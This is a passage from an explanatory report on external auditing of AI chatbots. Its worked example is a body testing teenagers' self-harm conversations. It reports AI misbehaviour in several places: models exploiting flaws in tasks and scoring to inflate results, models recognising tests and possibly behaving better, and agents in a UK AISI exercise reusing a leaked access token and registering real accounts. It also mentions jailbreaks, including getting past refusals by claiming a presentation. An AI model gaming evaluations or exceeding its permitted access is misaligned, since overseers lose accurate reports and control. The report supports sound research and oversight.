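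The European Union has tried to solve this by giving researchers a legal right to data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and the European Commission enforces its strictest rules against services that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 requires these very large services to share data with researchers. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has covered publicly accessible data, such as public posts. Access to non-public data depended on detailed rules, which the Commission adopted in July 2025, and an online portal, which opened that October (*Puppets or partners?*, 2026).

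A request for non-public data goes through these steps:

1. Researchers at a university or similar research organisation apply through the portal. They name the systemic risk they want to study and the data they need. They also disclose their funding and conflicts of interest and explain how they will protect the data.
2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the application. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. Under Article 40(8)(e), the researchers have to show that their request is necessary and proportionate.
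3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a formal request.
4. The company has 15 days to seek a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative.
5. The coordinator rules on the objection. The company then provides the data, sometimes only inside a secure "data vault" that restricts copying.
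6. The researchers publish their results free of charge.

This procedure has a big advantage over the arrangements inside AI companies, because a regulator, not the company, decides whether the researchers get access. The company also can't reject a request without offering an alternative.

Access has so far worked less well in practice. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes inconsistent vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months for researchers requesting public data. Platforms have refused access on the grounds that a project didn't exclusively study systemic risks in the EU. Even successful applicants may get data that differs from what ordinary users see. The Commission has begun to enforce the rule. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers.

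Access to non-public data is newer. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) expected the first decisions in late February 2026 and predicted a slow start, because researchers, regulators and platforms would have different expectations. A more basic difficulty, according to *Puppets or partners?*, is that researchers have to specify the data they need, but outsiders often don't know what a company records. The new rules should help by requiring companies to publish inventories of their data, but the rules don't settle which categories a company must make available.

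Article 40 became relevant to chatbots on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk that the DSA has no category for very large AI services.

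The scope of ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) matters a great deal for research on teenagers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the new duties, including data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) says that the designation covers retrieval but not conversation. A teenager who confides in a chatbot is mostly using the conversational part. Researchers would have a stronger case for data access if the chatbot had searched the web for a crisis line, or for a suicide method, during the conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of these questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

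### Data that users donate

Users can often get their own data when researchers can't. European and British privacy law lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, through a subject access request. One person's copy reveals little about how a system treats people in general, but researchers can pool many copies.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) studied Uber drivers in Britain. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers use their data rights, and drivers helped choose the questions. They pooled records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers and compared the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies fares and pay from trip to trip. Afterwards, drivers earned less and spent more time waiting for work, while Uber took a larger share. Pay also became less predictable and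 more unequal.

The drivers were volunteers, and those with a grievance may have been keener to take part. This matters less than it would in an opinion survey, because a driver's grievance doesn't change the fares in Uber's records. The format of the data was a bigger obstacle. Uber had organised it for its own purposes, so the researchers had to work out with drivers how to rebuild the measures that mattered to drivers. The researchers could also analyse only what Uber had recorded and handed over.

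Donated chatbot conversations would have the same strengths, but the bias would be harder to dismiss. People can delete their most painful chats before donating, and the teenagers most seriously harmed by a chatbot may be unable or unwilling to take part. The sample would also be small. Suppose 500 young people donated their histories, one in ten had disclosed thoughts of self-harm, and each of those had done so in three conversations (all illustrative figures). The body would have 150 relevant conversations. If none contained a failure, it could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 2%, twenty times the rate in its claim.

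### Simulated user accounts

Testers can also invent users. Penn HCI's *AI Auditing* summarises five types of audit for online platforms that Christian Sandvig and colleagues listed in 2014. In one of them, the "sock puppet" audit, researchers create false accounts, without using any real person's data, and record how the platform treats them. The researchers decide what each account does, so they can change one detail, such as age, and hold everything else constant.

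The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used this method for its August 2025 report, *Fake Friend*. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also tested 60 prompts repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers sometimes got an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend.

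The results are strong evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards were easy to get around, but they don't show how often it harms teenagers. The researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble, and real teenagers may ask different things in a different order. A campaign group may also define "harmful" broadly. The published prompts and responses are therefore more useful to another tester than the headline percentage.

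If a chatbot remembers past conversations, a tester with a new account may get quite different replies from a teenager who has used it daily for a year. Testers can first spend a few weeks building up a history by chatting about homework and football, but this may still look artificial.

### Interviews and field studies

None of these records show how people feel about a system or what they do because of it. Researchers have to ask people directly, and they can do so without the operator's consent. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) covers VioGén, a system Spain's interior ministry uses to assess the risk that a domestic violence victim will be attacked again. The ministry declined requests for an audit, so the Eticas Foundation worked with victims and published an external audit of cases where the system had underestimated the danger.

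Victims can describe things that no database records, such as what a police officer did with a low score. But people who volunteer to talk to an auditor are rarely representative, so interviews are better for learning how a harm happens than for measuring how often it happens.

Field studies follow users over time. In a March 2025 study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialise less with other people.

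Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so the study can't show whether heavy use made them lonely or lonely people used it more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, and it didn't include teenagers. A stronger design would assign some participants to use the chatbot less, which is difficult with any popular product and more so with children. If a child is suicidal, researchers have to intervene when they see danger, which changes the outcome they wanted to measure.

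### Testing without permission

Simulated accounts and some forms of data donation can bring testers into conflict with the company. Giving a false date of birth or trying to defeat a service's safeguards usually breaks its terms, and the company can close the account or threaten to sue. Losing the account can be enough to end a study, particularly one that needs 3,000 long conversations about self-harm.

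Social media researchers have already faced this problem. New York University's Ad Observatory gave volunteers a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, citing users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator. The Commission replied that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

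As Adan and colleagues note, researchers who probe AI models face the same two risks, losing access and legal threats. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" against both. The legal part is a promise by the developer not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed disclosure rules. The technical part would protect testers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or another independent body vet researchers, and by requiring the developer to give reasons and a chance to appeal when it closes an account. The technical part matters more to most testers, since any of them can lose an account without warning and few are ever sued.

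Longpre and many of the same colleagues developed the idea in 2025 in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*. They borrowed from software security, where outsiders have long reported flaws to companies under known rules. They recommended three changes:

- Testers would use a standard report form that states which system they tested, what went wrong and how to reproduce it.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, with safe-harbour protection for the people who report them.
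- A shared centre would pass each report to everyone it affects, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others, and deployers need to know too.

The shared centre would be especially useful for social harms. If a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager bad advice, the company that built a school tutoring app on the same model should hear about it, but the tester may not know that the app exists.

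Developers have mostly adopted the parts of the 2024 proposal that help with severe risks. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattack. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on a set of biology questions, and made participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes reward approved testers for work on subjects the company selected, and wouldn't protect someone who wanted to measure discrimination and publish the results. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, issued a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research that its customers can adopt. This comes closer to the 2024 proposal, but each company still decides whether to make the promise and what it covers.

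### Users' privacy

Privacy can be a good reason for a company to refuse to share chat logs, though companies sometimes use it as an excuse. The logs contain some of the most private things people write, including details about parents and friends who never agreed to having their information shared. A list of suicidal children, for example, would do terrible damage if it leaked.

The usual ways to protect privacy are to share less data and to remove whatever might identify people. Both make audits less reliable. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two systems, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor received aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Cutting down and anonymising the individual records could sharply increase the auditor's errors, even though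 comparing results between groups, the task it was given, is one of the simplest in the field.

For example, a hiring tool might pass 30% of men and 20% of women. With records for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, an auditor can measure the ten-point gap to within about four points. If the employer shares only 100 records for each sex to protect applicants' privacy, the margin of error grows to about twelve points, so the auditor can't rule out that the tool passes men and women at the same rate. Removing applicants' sex from the records would make the comparison impossible.

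Age raises the same problem for research on children. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's board of privacy regulators (EDPB), supports protecting minors but calls for platforms to balance this against every user's privacy. Under the guidelines, platforms should avoid age checks that unambiguously identify people, and the duty to protect minors doesn't by itself justify permanently storing a user's estimated age. This advice is sensible, but a researcher who asks for the conversations of users aged 13 to 17 may find that they aren't labelled by age. The guidelines concern online platforms, but a cautious chatbot company might well follow the same practice.

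Aggregate statistics, such as failure rates, avoid most of these dangers, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold them unless the groups are tiny. But an auditor who sees only the statistics has to trust that the company counted correctly. To protect privacy while checking the count, a few vetted people could compare it with a small random sample of the full records in a secure room.

### Routes for the teenage-user case

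Simulated accounts are the best starting point for the body testing a chatbot's conversations with teenage users, because its claim is about what the chatbot writes and it can't get enough real conversations to check a rate of 1 in 1,000. If it spread 3,000 conversations over 100 accounts, each account would have 30 conversations, or about 1,500 messages. The developer might mistake this for abuse. It might also contact emergency services about a child who doesn't exist, so the body would have to use test accounts that can't lead police to a real address, and have someone on call to explain. Before testing begins, the body could leave a dated list of the accounts with its lawyers, which would help prove good faith without alerting the developer.

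Donated conversations would make those tests more realistic. The body could ask adults aged 18 to 20 for chats they had at 16 or 17, which avoids asking children or their parents to hand over private chats. Even 150 such conversations would show how teenagers hint at self-harm, how long they talk before hinting at it, and whether the scripted messages resemble what they write. The psychiatrist should read the conversations first, remove names and remain available to the donors, some of whom may find rereading their chats upsetting.

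The crisis line's staff could help show what happens after teenagers talk to a chatbot by recording, without names, whether a caller mentions one and whether it encouraged or discouraged the call. They would never hear from teenagers whom the chatbot had talked out of calling, so the records could reveal a pattern without showing how common it is.

Requesting data under Article 40 would be slower. The body may not count as a research organisation, so it would probably need a university partner, and its access would depend on how much the chatbot's designation covers beyond search. It could still file a narrow request for the number of conversations in which the chatbot searched the web for information about suicide. A school that gives its pupils the chatbot might agree to share records sooner, if its contract lets the school see them.

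## Running the tests and judging the results

The teenage-user body now has test accounts and some donated conversations to imitate, so it can start testing the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations contain method information or discouragement from seeking help. A rate that low is easy to get wrong because a small change in the setup, scenarios or grading can create or hide more failures than the claim allows.

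### Fixing the version and the software around it

The body first records the app version, the account settings, the device and the dates of testing. A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the version number, so the body should also run the same 20 scenarios on the first day, halfway through and on the last day. If the replies shift noticeably, the chatbot may have changed during testing, and the body shouldn't pool the results.

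The same model can behave differently in two products because of its *harness*, the software around it, which includes standing instructions, memory, tools and rules for retrying a failed step. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). When the institute let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what the models could do.

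OpenAI wants testers to choose a harness that fits the claim they are testing. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest setup a capable user might build. To compare models, they should give every model the same tasks, scoring and budget. OpenAI also asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to include a run in Codex, its own coding agent, which is reasonable because many users work that way. But the playbook leaves open how to test what a model *tends* to do. The teenage-user claim is of this kind, and the right harness for testing it is the one teenagers get.

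Testing the app is slower than testing the model through its API, the interface for programmers. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), which covers four consumer chatbots, argues for testing finished products because the model's training is only one of three layers of safety. Transluce, which had special access to compare apps with APIs, found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners with crisis resources. The teenage-user body could therefore try out its scenarios quickly through the API, but it should run the final test in the app.

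### Writing the scenarios

A fixed script stops working after a few turns, because the chatbot's replies may include questions the script doesn't cover. Testers can instead have a second language model play the user. Experts write a profile of a person and a situation, and the second model improvises the user's messages from this.

Transluce used 157 such profiles in its mental health evaluation of August 2026, many of them difficult edge cases. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define the 14 behaviours it graded. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic.

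In the teenage-user case, the psychiatrist, the crisis-line worker and the panel of young adults would write the profiles together. One might describe a 15-year-old who uses the chatbot for chemistry homework, jokes about not being around for the exam, and says more only if the chatbot asks. To check the simulator, the engineers could mix its conversations with donated ones and ask the panel to tell them apart. If the panel can nearly always do so, the chatbot may also be able to.

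The test conversations also have to be long enough. Transluce's average about 20 messages, or roughly ten turns, while the claim about teenage users covers conversations of up to 50 turns. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, found that safeguards weakened and chatbots missed hints as conversations went on. A good share of the test conversations should therefore run to the full 50 turns.

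The body can borrow some material. Transluce published its profiles and grading rules, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. But a developer can train on anything public, even by accident, and its chatbot may then handle the published scenarios better than a real teenager's messages. So the body should write most of its scenarios itself and keep a third of them unused for later.

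### Grading the conversations

The body's budget allows two people to read every conversation, which takes 2,000 hours for 3,000 conversations. An automated judge, a language model that applies written grading rules, can do a first pass in far less time. People then decide the cases it flags.

The rules must cover replies that both help and harm the user. Axios reports that Transluce found it increasingly common for a model to urge the user to seek support and still write the farewell note or suicide-related story they asked for. The testing body for teenage users should record help and harm separately, so that a crisis-line number doesn't offset information about suicide methods in the same reply.

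Human graders also need checking. In a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), annotators judged whether a chatbot had broken its rules. They were unable to tell in 111 of 741 judgements (15%), even though the subjects were harmless, such as recipes and television plots. Two graders reading about a suicidal teenager will probably disagree at least as often. They should grade separately, and the psychiatrist should settle any differences without knowing who gave which grade.

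Testers usually validate an automated judge by comparing it with experts. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable for a broad benchmark, but overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge detects rare failures. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is a failure, a judge that passes every conversation agrees with the experts 99.9% of the time while missing every failure.

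A better check for the teenage-user body is to plant failures. The psychiatrist writes 100 conversations that clearly break the rules, and the engineers hide them among the real ones. If the graders catch 80, they miss about a fifth of failures. The planted cases have to include subtle ones, or the graders will look better than they are. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations also helps, but it can't replace this check. Even if a sample of 400 contains no failures, up to about 0.75% of the rest could still be bad, which is far above the claimed rate.

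Graders also flag harmless conversations as failures. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of them, a test of 3,000 conversations produces about 30 false alarms, compared with about 3 real failures if the true rate is 1 in 1,000. People therefore have to read every flagged conversation before counting it as a failure. Human review can also change headline results in safety testing. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

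### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the graders find no failures in 3,000 conversations. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, or about 3/*n* when failures are rare. For 3,000 conversations the bound is about 0.1%, so even a perfect result only just supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

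A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and the body would then need some 4,750 conversations to support the claim. A chatbot that fails in 1 conversation in 2,000 meets the claim, but it has about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 conversations. After a single failure, the report should therefore describe the evidence as insufficient instead of calling the claim false. The test plan should fix the number of conversations in advance, because a body that keeps adding conversations until the figure looks right will bias its result.

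All this assumes that the conversations are independent, but repeats of one scenario are not. A chatbot that handles a joke about self-harm well once will probably do so again. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the *effective sample*, the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative.

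With 100 scenarios, 30 runs of each and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 3,000 conversations are therefore equivalent to about 441 independent ones. The table shows the upper bound on the failure rate for four ways of dividing 3,000 conversations between scenarios and runs, when no failures are found. The last column divides the bound by 0.8 to allow for graders who miss a fifth of failures.

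| Scenarios × runs | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper bound | Upper bound if graders miss a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 1.0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 × 3 | 1.4 | 2,143 | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| 300 × 10 | 2.8 | 1,071 | 0.28% | 0.35% |
| 100 × 30 | 6.8 | 441 | 0.68% | 0.85% |

The bounds in the bottom row are far too high to support the claim. A bound of 0.68% is almost seven times the claimed rate, and 0.85% is eight and a half times. If teenagers had 2 million such conversations a year, as in the earlier illustration, the body could use the 0.85% bound to rule out only totals above 17,000 bad conversations a year, while the claimed rate would mean fewer than 2,000.

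Running the same 100 scenarios more often hardly helps. However many times the body repeats them, the effective sample can't exceed 100/0.2 = 500, so the bound can't fall below 0.6%. New scenarios help much more, although a few repeats still show whether a failure was a fluke. If the body ran 3,750 different scenarios once each and found no failures, it could support its claim even if its graders miss a fifth of failures. The simulator can help produce that many scenarios by varying age, slang and circumstances, but light variations on one profile will also give correlated results.

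The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and a test without failures can't be used to refine it. The body would have to estimate it from a pilot with an older chatbot that fails more often. Even a perfect calculation applies only to the mix of scenarios in the test. If real teenagers hint at self-harm in ways the experts didn't think of, the true failure rate could be higher.

### Recent tests of crisis conversations

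No recent test of social harms comes close to supporting a claim that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but most were designed to answer easier questions. Transluce's is the most ambitious, with more than 50,000 conversations across 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. That is about 650 conversations per variant, or roughly four per simulated user. Even if all 650 were independent, finding no harm in any of them would only put an upper bound of nearly 0.5% on the variant's rate of harm.

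The tests are still enough for comparing models, because every model faces the same simulated users. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, against 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. That difference is too large to be an accident of sampling. Transluce also found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. It is less certain what users of the older models experienced, because Transluce could reach those models only through the API, without the app's safeguards.

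The evaluation covers people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and isn't specifically about children. A smaller study by paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues focused on teenagers. They tested 25 popular chatbots in 75 conversations, using three stories from health worker training in which a teenager needed help with self-harm, sexual assault or drug use, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* reports that general assistants recognised that the teenager needed professional help in 90% of conversations, compared with 40% for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. General assistants referred the teenager to a specific resource in 73.3% of conversations, and companions did so in 11.1%.

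The gap between the two types of product is convincing. But each chatbot had only three conversations, which is too few to grade any individual one. Even three good conversations are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that 53% of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses were judged harmful. The responses came from 60 prompts run 20 times each, and repeated runs of a prompt tend to produce similar responses, which makes the estimate less precise. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.2, the 1,200 responses would be only as informative as 250 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from about three percentage points to six. That hardly affects the conclusion, because a harmful rate of 47%, the lower end of the wider range, would be just as alarming.

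The choice of scenarios affects the headline figures far more. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed nearly half of the child-safety scenarios in the KORA benchmark, which spans 25 kinds of risk. Transluce found almost no models endorsing suicide, but the two results are compatible because the tests set different tasks and count different things as failures. Readers can therefore compare models' failure rates within one test, but not between tests.

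### Searching for failures the script missed

Scenarios can only reveal failures somebody thought to look for. Transluce identified half of its 14 behaviours during the evaluation, including models' willingness to help with creative writing when the details suggest the story is about the user's own suicide. The teenage-user body should likewise set aside time for people to talk to the chatbot freely and try to make it fail.

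Humane Intelligence helped run a red-teaming exercise with NIST in October 2024. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to break them, but the results were not published. Even with a full report, 139 wouldn't be a failure rate, because nobody knows how many attacks ordinary users would try. Red teaming shows that a failure is possible, but testers have to write new scenarios to find out how common it is.

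The exercise was part of a NIST programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which combines three kinds of test. In *model testing*, testers send the application a fixed set of prompts. In *red teaming*, people try to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then answer a questionnaire. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications. An application could break a rule by releasing forbidden content or withholding permitted content, so a chatbot couldn't pass by refusing everything.

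NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Discuss a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Plan a meal around dietary needs | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but the three scores for each application are informative. Each kind of test gave the highest risk score for a different application, so a tester who used only red teaming would have missed the highest score for the other two. But the scores are rough. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from only eight set prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Field testers also rated the meal planner's risk at 2.03, while annotators who read the conversations rated it at 3.56. Users may not notice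 when an answer is bad for them, which is a good reason not to judge a chatbot for teenagers by whether they liked it.

The tasks stood in for more serious ones. Spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and dietary needs represented harms such as bias. Using stand-ins spares testers distress, but nobody has shown that a chatbot that withholds spoilers will also withhold suicide methods.

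Once the developer has fixed the failures, the body has to test again. It should use the scenarios it kept back, since a developer can easily correct the replies it has already seen in its logs. It should also check whether the new version ends conversations at the first mention of sadness. A small drop in failures is weak evidence that the fix worked. Suppose the body finds 3 failures in 3,000 conversations before the fix and none in 3,000 after it. Even if the fix had done nothing, all three failures would fall in the first round one time in eight.

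### Chatbots that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and the result then overstates how safely it behaves in ordinary use. Safety testers call this *evaluation awareness*, and it is among their hardest problems. In a test of GPT-5.5, Apollo Research gave the model reason to believe that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. The model scored between 99.6% and 100% anyway, so it showed little sign of underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in otherwise similar runs. OpenAI's playbook rightly presents both figures together, because the suspicion makes the good score less reassuring.

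Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model more careful. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between a model suspecting a test of ability, such as following a word count, and suspecting a test of conduct. It links the first suspicion to compliance with requests. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, found that some models become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher. A tester's own email address could therefore change the result in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

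Developers can try to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested by adding a calculated pattern to its internal values during the test. This requires white-box access and has side effects. The pattern can overlap with the model's representation of what the user wants, and unrelated patterns sometimes work just as well, so it isn't clear what the method removes.

The teenage-user body has cheaper options. It should give its test accounts ordinary names and email addresses that can't be traced to it. It could also run a few hundred scenarios in two versions, one in the tidy language of a clinical case and one with the spelling and digressions of the donated chats. If the chatbot does much better on the tidy version, artificial scenarios probably overstate how well it performs, whether or not it has recognised a test. A failure is harder to dismiss than a pass, because a chatbot that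 gives out method information even when it may suspect a test could well do the same for a real teenager.

### Short deadlines

Safety testers who work before a model's release often have to do all this in days. Apollo Research had three days for GPT-6 Astra, and METR had ten business days for Claude Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* shows what fits into such a period. In its first year, the institute planned three tiers of testing:

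- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Tests with some manual work, such as devising new attacks, take one to two weeks.
- Full expert red teaming, sometimes with studies of how much a model helps people, can take several weeks.

Worrying results in one tier trigger the next, slower tier. On this timetable, a tester with three days can run only the automated tests, which the institute describes as low in accuracy. The institute admits it doesn't know how often the quick tests miss something the slow ones would catch.

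To save time, UK AISI writes and approves its experiments before it gets the model, and drafts the report too, including the headline statements it expects. Preparing the methods early is sensible, but drafting the headlines is riskier because tired testers with a deadline may be slow to notice that the results don't fit them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) passes on advice from France's evaluation institute that testers with few resources should first work out which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those show something.

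A body that tests a released product has no such deadline, but it has to finish before the next version comes out. Ten graders working 20 hours a week each would need ten weeks to read 3,000 conversations twice, which is longer than the gap between Apollo Research's last two assessments of OpenAI models.

### Protecting testers and outsiders

Twenty hours a week of reading about suicidal children is also too much for most people. Content moderators do similar work, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The teenage-user body should tell applicants exactly what they will read, let anyone skip a conversation or stop without losing pay, and offer paid counselling. The counsellor should be from outside the team, because graders may not confide in a psychiatrist who also reviews their work.

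If the body limits each grader to eight hours a week, ten graders would need 25 weeks to read everything twice. If the automated judge goes first and people read only 100 flagged conversations and a random 400 others, they need about four weeks. This spares people much distressing material, but the result depends on how many failures the judge misses, so the planted failures become essential. The panel members need particular care because the messages may resemble their own past. They can help write profiles without grading hundreds of conversations.

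Tests can also alarm people outside the team. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that when researchers posed as pupils in a psychiatric crisis on two school apps, someone phoned the account's listed guardian within 15 minutes. This was an excellent result for the apps, but it means that the guardian listed for a test has to be a colleague who is expecting the call. The testing body should end the call at once so that it doesn't keep a crisis worker from a real child.

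Agents need stricter limits because they can act as well as talk. In a simulated cyberattack that began on 25 July 2026, UK AISI gave models live internet access but did not tell them how they could use it. It later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with real internet services, according to OpenAI (2026). The institute noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. Models also reached real websites in Irregular's tests, which were meant to run offline, because a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet.

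The teenage-user body's chatbot only writes replies, but a tester of hiring agents or AI assistants could have the same problem if the system emailed a real applicant or filed a real complaint. The tester should give the system invented contacts and accounts, block every outside connection the test doesn't need, and watch network traffic during the test. Telling the model to stay inside the test is also worthwhile, but the block has to work even if the model ignores that instruction.

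## Publishing findings and protecting confidential information

The teenage-user testing body must now decide who sees the failure rate it found, in what detail and when. It can make most of these decisions alone because it tested through ordinary accounts. A tester that accepts confidential material from a developer gives up some control over what it publishes when it signs the contract. These contracts drew wider attention in October 2026, when Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets.

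### Terms to settle before testing

| Term | What it is good for | What can go wrong | A limit to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance sight of the draft | The company can spot mistakes and accidental leaks | It uses the time to prepare a rebuttal or a lawsuit | A fixed period, perhaps 14 days |
| Correction of errors | The company knows its own product's settings | It argues over wording until the tester softens it | The tester decides, and prints the company's reply |
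| Redaction | It protects trade secrets, users' privacy and dangerous details | The company calls a bad result confidential | A closed list of grounds |
| Delay | The company can fix the fault first | It keeps asking for more time | An end date that nobody can extend |
| Veto | It reassures a company that is sharing secrets for the first time | The report never appears | No veto |
| The right to say what is missing | Readers can allow for the gaps | Readers still can't see the evidence | A note on the place and reason for each redaction |

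Letting a company veto a report is far worse than letting it redact passages, because readers can see a redaction but won't know about a report that was never published. A veto can also weaken a report without being used, if the tester softens the draft to avoid one. A tester should be suspicious if a company won't let it disclose what has been left out, since this disclosure would do an honest company very little harm.

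### OpenAI's standard terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outsiders who test models before release. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but they have to leave out confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval first.

The contracts define confidential information very broadly, including unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the contract. A tester therefore couldn't tell readers what it had agreed to, although OpenAI has now published some of the terms.

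Other provisions are less restrictive. A model no longer counts as non-public once OpenAI releases it, and under one excerpt the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The same excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial results without approval if they got them from the public version. If the teenage-user body ever signs a contract for deeper access, it should insist on that exemption. Otherwise it could lose the right to publish work it can already do without permission.

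OpenAI reviews drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. The company will often be right about facts such as which filters were on. But if its approval depends on accuracy, it also has the last word on disputed facts, such as whether a reply discouraged a teenager from seeking help. A tester should welcome corrections but make the final decision on disputed facts itself.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

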